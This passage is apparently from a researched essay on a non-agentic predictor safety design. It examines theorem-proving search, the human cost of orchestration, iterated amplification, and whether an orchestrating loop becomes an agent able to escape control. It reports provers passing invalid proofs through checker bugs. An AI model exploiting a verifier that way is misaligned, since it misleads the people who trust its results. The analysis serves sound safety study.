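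The second goal takes more steps. For natural numbers, a < b means a + 1 ≤ b, so the predictor can suggest going through an intermediate number m. This leaves two goals, n′ + 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 2(n′ + 1), with m undecided. A search can't treat them as separate problems, because a choice of m that helps prove one may make the other impossible to prove. If the predictor picks m = n′ + 2, they become independent. The first becomes n′ + 2 ≤ n′ + 2, which a single tactic closes, and the other takes a few more steps of elementary algebra.

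The tactic makes each split, as `cases n` did when it turned one goal into two. The checker certifies that proofs of the new goals would together prove the old one. A search rule then determines where to spend effort, such as whether to request more tactics for the second case or go back and try something other than `cases n`.

The predictor in NanoProof has a billion parameters. It reads the text of one goal and suggests six tactics, each at most 24 tokens long. It does not receive the original theorem or the earlier tactics, though the goal includes any facts those tactics added. This is factored decomposition with a predictor that is single-pass in the loose sense. Its answers are far shorter than the replies in the Tower of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, which are at least 256 tokens long. Many other provers show the predictor all the open goals together.

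### Legal steps that lead nowhere

The predictor could also have picked m = 0. Lean would accept that, because 0 is a natural number, but the search would then have to prove n′ + 2 ≤ 0, which is false. Lean checks only that the old goal follows from the new ones, not that the new ones can be proved.

Other legal steps are harmless but make no progress. One tactic can turn n < 2 × n into n < n × 2, and another can turn it back. In a typical run of NanoProof, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the search had already passed through, and the program discarded them. One proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) took 30 tactics, including one that referred to the squares of sines and cosines, although three of the 30 were enough. Kripner and Straka remove unneeded tactics with a program that deletes them one at a time and tests whether the proof still works. It shortened 59% of proofs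 with more than one tactic.

We estimated earlier that a perfect check on each of 20 steps would cut the work to about 40 calls. That assumed the checker could identify the right step, but Lean checks only whether a step is legal. If every goal allows three legal tactics, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of 20 tactics, and perhaps only a few of them finish the proof.

Many provers choose among them using a value estimate, a prediction of how far a goal is from being proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind. For each goal, its three-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. When a tactic leaves several goals, the estimate counts only the longest branch, which favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.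 NanoProof's network produces its estimate in one forward pass, so the estimate is single-pass even in the strict sense.

Each round of the tree search starts at the theorem and follows the most promising tactics down to a goal that the search hasn't explored. The network suggests tactics for that goal, Lean runs them, and the program uses the new value estimates to update the ones higher up, so the next round may follow different tactics. A goal needs only one successful tactic, but a tactic succeeds only if all the goals it leaves have proofs. This structure is much like the tree of "there is" and "for every" statements in the discussion of HCH.

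A search can also work without value estimates. *BFS-Prover* (2025) ranks unfinished proofs by the probability the predictor assigned to their tactics and always extends the highest-ranked one. It proved 70.8% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark drawn from school competitions and mathematics courses. HunyuanProver, which had a value model, proved 68.4%. However, BFS-Prover could make up to 2.5 million calls to the predictor per problem, and its score rose only logarithmically with the number of search passes.

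### One Go player, with and without search

The board game Go gives a cleaner measure of what an outside search adds, because researchers tested the same network with and without search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched and 3,055 when the network played its top-ranked move without looking ahead.

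On this scale, a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. With a gap of 2,130 points, the formula gives the weaker player about one win in 200,000 games. The network was still strong by itself, with a rating close to that of the first AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

Go resembles theorem proving in that the rules determine which moves are legal but not which are good. But Go is an unusually favourable case, since there are at most 361 places to play and every game ends with a clear result. In theorem proving, a tactic can be almost any line of text, and a failed search may only mean that time ran out. The gap in ratings between AlphaGo Zero with and without search understates how much search contributed, because the network had been trained to imitate the moves that the search chose.

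AlphaProof improved steadily with more search, but the gains took a lot more compute. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry. It proved 33.2% of them with two minutes per problem on one TPU, Google's machine-learning chip, and 43.7% with 12 hours. That is an average gain of a little over one percentage point for each doubling of the search.

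Training changed the results more. By the end of training, AlphaProof could prove about 30% of these problems with only 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions of the same network never reached that rate, even with far more search. If a predictor rarely suggests the right tactic, the search can become impractically long.

### From GPT-f to an Olympiad medal

OpenAI's GPT-f, from 2020, was an early system that searched for proofs using steps suggested by a language model. A later version, trained repeatedly on the proofs it had found, scored 36.6% on miniF2F. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, from 2022, reached 41.0%. It treated each goal as a separate problem, so a search could reuse a proof wherever the same goal recurred.

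In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) more than doubled that score with BFS-Prover-V2. The search rule is still simple, with three suggested tactics per state and no value estimates. Most of the improvement came from training. The system attempted about three million formal problems over many rounds and learned from the tactics in its successful proofs, except those it already predicted easily or that seemed needlessly complicated. When progress stalled, the researchers had the current model solve all the old problems again, often with shorter proofs, and trained a new model on the results.

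| Prover | Budget per problem | Score on miniF2F test problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, later version | Not published | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 64 × 5,000 | 41.0% |
| NanoProof | 16 attempts, 512 search rounds each | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | 70.8% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | Several runs combined | 82.4% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | Several runs combined | 86.1% |
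| AlphaProof | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% |
| AlphaProof | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% |
| AlphaProof, with extra training for each problem | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% |

The scores are only roughly comparable. The systems used different versions of Lean, and AlphaProof and NanoProof used a version of the benchmark with corrected problem statements. The budgets also leave out training, where AlphaProof used the most computation. Its main reinforcement learning phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Kripner and Straka estimate that NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total computation.

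In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the five problems given to AlphaProof required an answer as well as a proof, so a general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then spent two to three days on each problem it solved, generating easier or more general variants of the problem and training on them.

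This extra training changed the network's weights while it was working on a problem. A Predictor that keeps no memory between queries, as Bengio and colleagues require, could not do this. On the past IMO problems, AlphaProof scored 43.7% without the extra training and 58.3% with it, at 500 TPU-days per problem. The lower score is the relevant one for a fixed predictor with an outside search.

### The same prover with and without written reasoning

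*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison of proving with and without a chain of thought. Its models write a complete proof, which Lean checks only at the end. Depending on the prompt, they either plan the proof in ordinary language first or write it immediately. The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems for which at least one attempt succeeded.

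| Attempts per problem | 7 billion parameters, immediate proof | 7 billion parameters, chain of thought | 671 billion parameters, immediate proof | 671 billion parameters, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 73.2% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

Repeated attempts did not make up for the missing plan. In the larger model, the gap between planned and immediate proofs grew from 2.4 points with one attempt to 10.6 points with 8,192. Its immediate proofs did worse after 8,192 attempts than its planned proofs did after 32, despite using about 29 times as many tokens in total. The plan mattered more on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a difficult undergraduate competition. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the larger model solved 49 of 658 problems with a chain of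 thought and 16 without. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) describes an earlier version of the system, which also did better with a chain of thought in most settings.

A model that writes a proof immediately still makes many passes, one for each token, and the larger model's immediate proofs averaged 762 tokens. Formal proofs often state intermediate results and use them later, so the model is reading its own earlier work as it writes. The larger model also added short English comments that resembled reasoning. The comparison therefore measures the loss from removing the plan while leaving most of this self-conditioning in place. A predictor limited to one pass would presumably lose more.

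Tactic search removes the dependence on unchecked text. The predictor gets its input from Lean, and every fact in that input is either an assumption or something Lean has accepted as following from the assumptions, provided the remaining goals have proofs. An early mistake can waste effort, but it can't appear in the input as an established result.

The seven-billion-parameter BFS-Prover-V2 scored 82.4% with tactic search. DeepSeek's model of the same size scored 75.0% without a chain of thought and 82.0% with one, so tactic search seems to help about as much as a chain of thought. But the two models had different training, and BFS-Prover-V2's score combines several runs with no fixed limit. A proper comparison would use the same model for tactic search, proofs written without a chain of thought, and proofs written with one.

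AlphaProof's results are stronger evidence for tactic search on harder problems. On the PutnamBench problems that Hubert and colleagues held back for testing, DeepSeek's large model solved 5.3% with a chain of thought, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% with two TPU-minutes per problem and 39.4% with 12 TPU-hours. AlphaProof had far fewer parameters, but it probably used more than twice as much total computation, according to rough estimates from Kripner and Straka.

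Lean itself supplies part of this ability. One problem is to prove that f(84) = 997, where f(n) is n − 3 when n is at least 1,000 and f(f(n + 5)) when n is smaller. DeepSeek's model wrote more than 2,000 lines of intermediate results. BFS-Prover-V2 needed one tactic, `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which tells Lean to keep simplifying with the two rules that define f. Lean, an ordinary program, then carried out the long chain of dependent steps instead of the model. Few subjects outside mathematics and programming have tools that can do this.

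### When a reasoning model drafts the lemmas

In all the tactic searches described so far, splits came from tactics that the predictor suggested for the current goal. Many recent systems begin with a larger split, in which a general reasoning model drafts a list of lemmas for the theorem and a specialised prover works on them.

Xin and colleagues added such a planner to BFS-Prover-V2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lists lemmas in Lean, and copies of the prover search for a proof of one lemma at a time. Once a lemma is proved, later steps can use it. When the provers get stuck, Gemini revises the plan using the lemmas proved so far, often by breaking the difficult lemma into smaller ones. The score on miniF2F rose from 86.1% to 95.1%, so the planner removed about two thirds of the failures.

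*Hilbert* (2025) describes a similar system that keeps splitting lemmas until the prover can handle the pieces. One version used DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter prover without a chain of thought. The prover solved 61.3% of the miniF2F problems by itself in four attempts, and 98.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the lemmas. With its own chain of thought, it reached only 82.0%, even with 8,192 attempts. The loop therefore recovered about 180% of the gap between the prover's scores without and with a chain of thought, but we can infer little about the design from this figure, because Gemini did the reasoning.

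The result does suggest that the prover can manage without a chain of thought once someone has found good lemmas. A mathematician, instead of Gemini, could write the lemmas, which would bring Hilbert close to the design but take expert time. She would have to choose them well, because Hilbert's score varied with the planner. With another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, it scored 99.2% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and 90.8% when gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did.

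A prover needs more than a large number of intermediate steps to succeed. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) studied models that search a library, write proofs and edit them after feedback from Lean. Additional training on these tasks raised the average number of intermediate steps in first drafts for difficult problems from about five to nearly ten. Yet a DeepSeek model had a higher success rate, though the steps in its proofs were spaced further apart, so the number of steps can't explain its higher success rate.

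The two main benchmarks differ in how much recent progress depends on reasoning models. On miniF2F, which is nearly solved, ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 99.6% of the test problems by combining a long chain of thought with frequent feedback from Lean. But AlphaProof also reached 99.6%, with a network that writes only tactics, so a chain of thought is not essential at this level if the developer can pay for enough training.

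PutnamBench had seemed much harder, but progress on it has been very fast. AlphaProof's best score on the benchmark's held-out part was 56.1%, after 500 TPU-days of extra training per problem. According to leaderboard data that *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites, five systems had reported solving all 672 problems by 30 September 2026, four of them with the final answers included in the problem statements. The developers of one of the five, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, report that an average proof used about 18 lemmas, took about six hours and cost $74, and that the most expensive cost $1,469.

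Reasoning models probably account for much of that jump. According to the leaderboard, one of the five systems is based on DeepSeek V4, a general language model, and lemmas drafted by such models had already raised scores on miniF2F. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a search with small models could match large language models with the same amount of computation. They think the best approach may combine the two.

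Harder tests already exist. A leaderboard on the Lean project's website ranks systems on difficult formalization problems, and Axiom Math's prover is first, with 264 solved.

### Proofs of the wrong statement, and proofs that aren't proofs

A proof checker can certify only statements written in its own formal language. Programmers use Lean to verify some software and cryptography, and scientists have formalised parts of physics and chemistry, but Lean cannot check a diagnosis, a business plan or an election forecast. Coverage is uneven even in mathematics. AlphaProof did not attempt olympiad geometry because Lean's library lacked much of the material those problems need. With its largest compute budget, it solved 75.7% of past IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics. Competition problems also use a fixed stock of concepts, while research mathematics, as Hubert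 and colleagues point out, often requires new ones.

Somebody also has to translate the problem into a formal statement, and the translation may be wrong. Lean will accept a correct proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. It will also accept any conclusion if the assumptions contradict one another, for example if they require x to be both greater than 2 and less than 1. *ProofGate* argues that published scores fail to separate three questions: whether the proof is sound, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the assumptions are contradictory. Its audit checks for all three kinds of failure, partly by trying to disprove the statement. In the outside loop, a machine can check the proof, but a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the original problem.

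Provers can exploit bugs in a checker. Kripner and Straka found that NanoProof had "proved" 12 problems with invalid proofs because the interface that ran its tactics skipped part of Lean's verification. Lean rejected their example of such a proof when it was submitted as ordinary code. They now verify every finished proof separately.

Something similar may have affected DeepSeek's results. With 1,024 attempts per PutnamBench problem, the seven-billion-parameter model solved 23 problems without a chain of thought and 11 with one, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. Ren and colleagues attributed its success to an unusual technique involving the sizes of finite sets. In a discussion among Lean users, Poiroux, Rute and Baksys (2025) examined a wrong proof that the checker had accepted, and Rute (2025) suspected that the technique triggered the bug. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer,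 the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, raised similar concerns. Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by only one problem, so the comparison on that benchmark should hold, but the PutnamBench result is not good evidence that a chain of thought hurts performance.

Bugs in proof checkers are still a danger. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that lets a bogus proof of the theorem, only a few lines long, pass. Anthropic had recently announced a real formalization of 13 million lines. No one could check that many lines by reading them, so confidence in such a proof depends on the checker.

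A search that submits millions of tactics and keeps whatever passes will eventually keep an invalid step that the checker misses because of a bug. This requires no intention to cheat and applies equally to a non-agentic predictor, because the loop selects the steps. Checking the finished proof with independently written software would catch many of these errors, but not a mistake in the statement being proved.

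### What a predictor without rewards would lack

Most of these provers learned by trial and error. AlphaProof attempted to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, and its training penalised every extra tactic, so it favoured tactics that led to short proofs. BFS-Prover-V2 trained on the tactics that appeared in its successful proofs. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose must not be trained this way, because their design prohibits rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. The highest scores for tactic search therefore come from predictors that this design excludes.

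A predictor could still learn from proofs that people have written. Lean's main library contains about 255,000, and AlphaProof trained on some 300,000 individual steps from this source before its reinforcement learning. It was far weaker at that stage than in its final form, but the earlier performance matters more for this design. The figures for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 give a rough idea of what imitation can achieve. The base model solved nearly a third of the miniF2F test problems when shown three examples, and supervised training raised this to roughly half. But the training data included proofs that an earlier prover had found, so the model was not imitating only people.

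Value estimates may be easier to reconcile with the ban on rewards. "This goal has a proof of at most ten tactics" is either true or false, so the Predictor could assign it a probability, and a search could use that probability to choose where to look next. NanoProof's training data already include how far each step in a human proof is from the end. However, human proofs contain few dead ends, and a predictor trained only on successful proofs may not recognise a hopeless goal. Records of past searches would supply examples of dead ends. Lean would have verified the successful proofs in those records, but a search that ran out of time would not prove that its goal was hopeless.

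A Predictor that returns only probabilities can't suggest tactics itself, so another program would have to list candidates for it to rate, perhaps by trying common tactics with theorems from the library. A model trained to write the tactics that worked before would give better suggestions, but it would be learning from success, which the ban is meant to prevent.

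## How much human time the design costs

A tactic search can run unattended for days because Lean checks every step. On problems that no machine can check, a person usually has to write the subqueries and read the answers, which limits the whole system to that person's pace.

### A simple cost model

The time she spends is roughly

human time = setup + number of subqueries × (time to read the last answer + time to write the next subquery).

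Setup means understanding the problem and planning how to split it. Only subqueries that a person writes count toward human time, since a program can generate others with almost no human effort.

Suppose a reasoning model would solve a problem with a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens, and a human orchestrator replaces that chain with 400 subqueries, each covering about 50 tokens of reasoning. If she needs a minute to read each answer and write the next question, the work takes 400 minutes, or 6.7 hours, not counting setup. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would finish the chain in 200 seconds, so she takes 120 times as long.

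Larger questions can reduce the total. If each one covers 20 of the original steps, she asks 20 questions and finishes in 20 minutes. However, the predictor may fail at 20 steps in one pass even if it never fails at one, and then she has to ask again. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success and she can recognise a wrong answer within the minute. The larger questions then save time as long as the predictor gets more than one attempt in 20 right. But an answer that skips 20 steps is harder to judge. If each attempt takes her ten minutes, the predictor has to be right more than half the time to save any time.

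### Trees, and the wait for an answer

When a problem splits into a tree, the number of subqueries can grow exponentially with the tree's depth. If every question has *b* subquestions and the tree is *d* levels deep, there are *b*^*d* subquestions at the bottom and *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* in total. The table shows how long one person would need at a minute per subquestion.

| Subquestions per question | 2 levels | 3 levels | 5 levels |
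|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 minutes | 14 minutes | 1 hour |
| 3 | 12 minutes | 39 minutes | 6 hours |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 2.6 hours | 65 hours |
| 10 | 1.8 hours | 18.5 hours | 1,852 hours |

The last figure is about a year of full-time work. An orchestrator therefore has time for a deep tree only if the tree is narrow or the predictor can answer most questions without further splitting.

Several people can share a tree to get the answer sooner. In the five-level tree with three subquestions per question, each split takes a person three minutes. With 81 people, one for each split on the widest level, the wait could fall from six hours to about 15 minutes. But the total human time would rise, because each helper would have to read and understand the question they receive. The helpers would also see only part of the problem, as Ought's volunteers did.

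Adding people or copies of the predictor doesn't save time on a chain of dependent steps, because each step has to wait for the one before it. A problem that needs 400 successive rounds takes at least 6.7 hours at a minute per round.

### What people spent on summarising novels

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) timed OpenAI's contract labellers on a task with this tree structure. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

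People writing summaries of single passages to train the model took about 2.5 minutes to read each passage and four to write the summary. At that rate, 200 passages take almost 22 hours, not counting the time to combine the summaries. Reading a whole book took just over 12 hours on average, and summarising it took another hour. If people did everything, splitting the task would therefore take longer than leaving it whole, so it saves time only when the model answers most of the pieces.

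These timings also suggest that a minute per subquery may be too little when the answers are long. At 6.5 minutes each, the 400 steps in the hypothetical example would take 43 hours. Writing a question is probably quicker than writing a summary, but the orchestrator may also need time to decide what to ask.

The human time went into training, and the finished system needed none to summarise a new book. Wu and colleagues estimate that people could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books in the time the labelling took. At 13 hours a book, that is up to 26,000 hours.

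The summaries were usually much worse than human ones, although raters gave just over 5% of those from the best model six points out of seven. Errors in the lower summaries carried over into the higher ones. A program that cuts text by length can't detect when a passage needs more context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only part of the chapter and summarised this as a proposal of marriage. An orchestrator who had read the book would have avoided this mistake, but reading it would have added 12 hours of setup.

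### Using the same split many times

A program that splits problems automatically spreads its design time over all its uses. If someone spends 40 hours designing a program that answers one kind of question about research papers, the design time is 2.4 minutes per paper if the program is used on 1,000 papers, but 20 hours per paper if it is used on two. Ought's staff repaired programs of this kind by hand in *Iterated Decomposition*.

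The saving depends on similar problems recurring. Wu and colleagues say their way of splitting applies only to summarisation. *please measure verification burden*, a forum post about proving software correct, describes a similar limit in formal proof. Developers can always reduce the work of proofs in one area by writing special tactics for it, but those tactics don't help in other areas.

A fixed program also prevents the orchestrator from changing course. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, where a detail may turn out to matter only many chapters later, and their program can't go back and ask about it. For an open research problem, the first few answers often reveal that the original plan was wrong, so somebody would have to keep rewriting the program and could never spread the design time over many uses.

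### What people still do when a machine checks the proof

People using a proof checker still have to write and check the formal statement. Until recently, they also had to write the formal proof. John D. Cook's blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes a 2005 rule of thumb from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about 40 hours.

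Cook supposes that formalising a page of a research paper takes 20 times as much work, or 800 hours. At that rate, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the proof in Lean. The comparison is rough, because the factor of 20 is a guess and the 17 hours are presumably elapsed time on many machines. One reader of Cook's post put the computing cost at one or two million dollars, without giving a source.

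A project on sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space, gives more detail about the human share. Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional case in 2016, and in March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started formalising her proof. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that people wrote the definitions, the main statement, about 20,000 lines of Lean and a blueprint (a detailed plan of the proof). In February 2026, Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., finished the formal proof in five days and brought it to 80,000 lines.

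Hariharan and colleagues give dates rather than working hours, so the human time is unknown. Work also continued after the proof was complete. Shortening it to 60,000 lines was harder than generating it, and people are still investigating how closely Gauss's version follows the planned argument. The team wanted a readable library that others could build on, and passing Lean's checks doesn't guarantee that.

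Someone who wants to know only whether the theorem is true has much less to read. The theorem in Lean is a single equation between the greatest possible density in eight dimensions and the density of a regular arrangement called E₈. Its meaning depends on a few short definitions, one of which sets each ball's radius to half the minimum distance between centres. If somebody left out the "half", the balls could overlap, the E₈ balls would cover all of space, and both densities would equal 1. The equation would still be true but trivial, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. A specialist may need minutes or hours to check for such slips, depending on how many new definitions the problem needs, but a longer proof doesn't add to that time.

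Scientific American describes Gauss as an agent-based language model, so it is not a single-pass predictor. The project is therefore evidence about the human work that remains once a machine can find and check proofs, but it doesn't show whether a predictor could find them without written reasoning.

### Training the predictor to imitate the whole tree

Human time could also go into training the predictor to answer directly the questions that a person once had to split for it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one version of this, called iterated amplification.

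One of their test tasks amounts to repeating the same shuffle of up to 64 cards and finding where one card ends up. Suppose the question is where the card in position 5 will be after 60 shuffles. The orchestrator asks the model where it will be after 30, and the model outputs 17. She then asks where a card in position 17 will be after another 30 shuffles, and the model outputs 52, which is the final answer. The model trains on the original question paired with this answer, and later it can answer questions about 60 shuffles directly. It learned about 30 shuffles in the same way, from questions about 15.

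Each time the model improves, the human orchestrator can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which become new training examples. If this works, the model eventually approximates a very large team of people like her. To save more of her time, a second model learns to imitate how she chooses subquestions and combines answers, then produces most of the training data in her place.

In the experiments, a simple program replaced the person. Training used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to this program, depending on the task, while training the model directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. If a person handled each call in a minute, the work would take 100 to 400 hours, and new questions of the same kind would then need none of that person's time. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more calls. They also acknowledge that their experiments provide no evidence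 about whether people can split such tasks, because the method for splitting the experimental tasks was already built into the program.

In exchange for this saving, the designer gives up the readable record of reasoning that was meant to stay outside the network. Christiano and colleagues describe the tree as something to discard after training. The trained model then reasons inside the network, where nobody can read the steps, and it may reach its answers by a completely different procedure.

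A single-pass model has a fixed number of layers, which also limits the depth of the tree it can learn to imitate. Where no shortcut exists, the designer has to bring back the outside loop or allow written reasoning.

Iterated amplification does not have to use rewards. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines a version called imitative amplification, in which the model only learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. The 2018 experiments also used ordinary supervised learning. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would involve training the model to maximise a learned reward, which a designer following Bengio and colleagues could not allow.

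### How much attention AI agents need in 2026

Current AI agents still need a good deal of human attention, but far less than a single-pass predictor would, because they write out long chains of reasoning and choose most of their own steps.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents inside the company worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day its research staff worked. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures.

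If the predictor in this design answers in one second and the orchestrator then needs a minute before the next query, the predictor runs for about one minute in each hour of her time. OpenAI's agents ran for about three hours per hour of human work, nearly 190 times as long. Running time doesn't measure useful output, but the ratio gives a rough idea of how much more work one person can start when the model chooses its own steps.

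Some people report needing only a few interventions. In *Maths with Claude*, a mathematician reports that Claude needed under two hours and occasional supervision to do work that would have taken him hours or days. Claude then got stuck on a proof, but found a correct one about five minutes after he suggested defining a particular function. *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026) describes a similar case, a search for better solutions to an open problem. Agents ran experiments around the clock, and the breakthrough came when a person reformulated the quantity they were trying to maximise.

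These are single cases, and people are more likely to write about successes. They suggest that human attention is most valuable for finding a new approach to a problem and much less valuable for repeated routine steps. An orchestrator who queries a single-pass predictor has to do both kinds of work. She could leave routine steps to a program only if she knows in advance what they will be.

Code review provides evidence of what happens when people have too much output to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of using AI tools to double the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew more slowly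 than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and most of the extra work got less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so the less careful review did no obvious damage. But that measure misses many kinds of defect, and the study covers only one company.

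AI-written code may take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

After 300 plausible answers, the orchestrator may start to approve them without reading closely. The loop would then make as many errors as an unchecked one and still take hours of her time. She could instead check a random sample carefully, but this works only if she can tolerate some mistakes.

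### When the time is worth spending

The human time is easiest to justify for rare questions with serious consequences. An expert who spends a day questioning a predictor about whether a new drug is safe, or whether a dam design could fail, adds little to the months people already spend on such decisions. Some of that day would be needed anyway, because whoever signs the decision should understand the reasons for it, and working through the subqueries is one way to learn them. A wait of several hours also does little harm.

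A continuous service that receives 1,000 questions a day, each needing 20 minutes of an orchestrator's time, would need about 42 people working eight-hour days. If each question took 6.7 hours, it would need more than 800. Routine work like this is practical only if the predictor can answer directly or a reusable program splits the questions.

A mixed arrangement would take much less human time. If the predictor answered 99% of the questions directly and a person handled only the other ten, she would need a little over three hours a day. This depends on reliably identifying the questions the predictor is likely to get wrong when it answers directly, because she would never see a mistake it made confidently.

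A person in the loop is also too slow for anything that needs an answer within seconds. If someone is breaking into a computer network, 20 one-minute rounds may take longer than the attack. The Guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose has to judge every action before the agent it supervises takes it. If each judgement required a human-run loop, the agent would spend nearly all its time waiting, so the Guardrail would have to rely on direct answers or automatic splitting. Any developer under pressure to work faster also has an incentive to let a model take over as orchestrator.

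## Whether the orchestrating loop becomes the agent

Replacing the human orchestrator with a model saves people time, but it may defeat the purpose of the design, because the orchestrator could be an agent even if the predictor is not. The worry remains when a person orchestrates, because the loop still includes memory, planning and action based on the answers, which the predictor lacks on its own. To tell whether a loop is an agent, we need a test that applies to the parts as well as the whole.

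### Three ingredients of agency

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described agency as a combination of three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it, affordances are the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developer gives one class twice the weight of another.

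They argue that a system needs all three properties to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one of them would eliminate most of the danger. Their Predictor should be highly intelligent, but it can only output probabilities, and its training should leave it with no preference about what happens next.

The predictor lacks the memory an agent needs to hold its goal, but an outside loop has it, in the orchestrator's notes or a program's variables. Bengio and colleagues point out that code can use even a language model trained only to predict text to pursue a goal, by including the goal in every prompt. Each output is then a sample of what a person with that goal would probably have written.

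### Four orchestrators

| Orchestrator | Who sets the goal | Who picks the next query | Who can stop the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The person, or whoever asked for the work | The person, after reading the earlier answers | The person, at any step |
| A fixed program | Whoever writes or runs it | The program, by rules written in advance | Whoever runs it |
| A proof search | Whoever supplies the theorem | The search, guided by the predictor's suggestions and estimates | Whoever runs it |
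| Another model | A user, but the model interprets the goal and adds subgoals | The model | A person, if someone is watching and still controls the model's access |

A person using a predictor is an agent, as is a person using an encyclopedia. She had goals before she opened the program, and the predictor helps her pursue them more intelligently. The worrying case would be a loop that pursues a goal nobody in it chose.

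Fixed programs differ in how goal-directed they are. The one that solved the Tower of Hanoi queries the predictor for the next move, records it and repeats. It never compares outcomes, so it has little goal-directedness of its own. But an equally short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next query and repeat. Bengio and colleagues give almost exactly this loop as an example of how a user might turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. To judge whether a loop run by a fixed program is an agent, we therefore need to know whether it chooses actions for their expected outcomes, and what those actions can affect.

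A proof search is goal-directed by the standard of the chess program. It works toward a finished proof, and its record of open goals lets it do so over millions of steps. It is therefore an agent, but a very limited one. It has no information about anything outside formal mathematics, and its only action is to send a line of text to Lean, provided the machine that runs Lean blocks everything else. The predictor inside the search may have the same goal. AlphaProof's network learned from rewards for finding proofs, whereas a network that only imitated human proofs would have had no reward to pursue.

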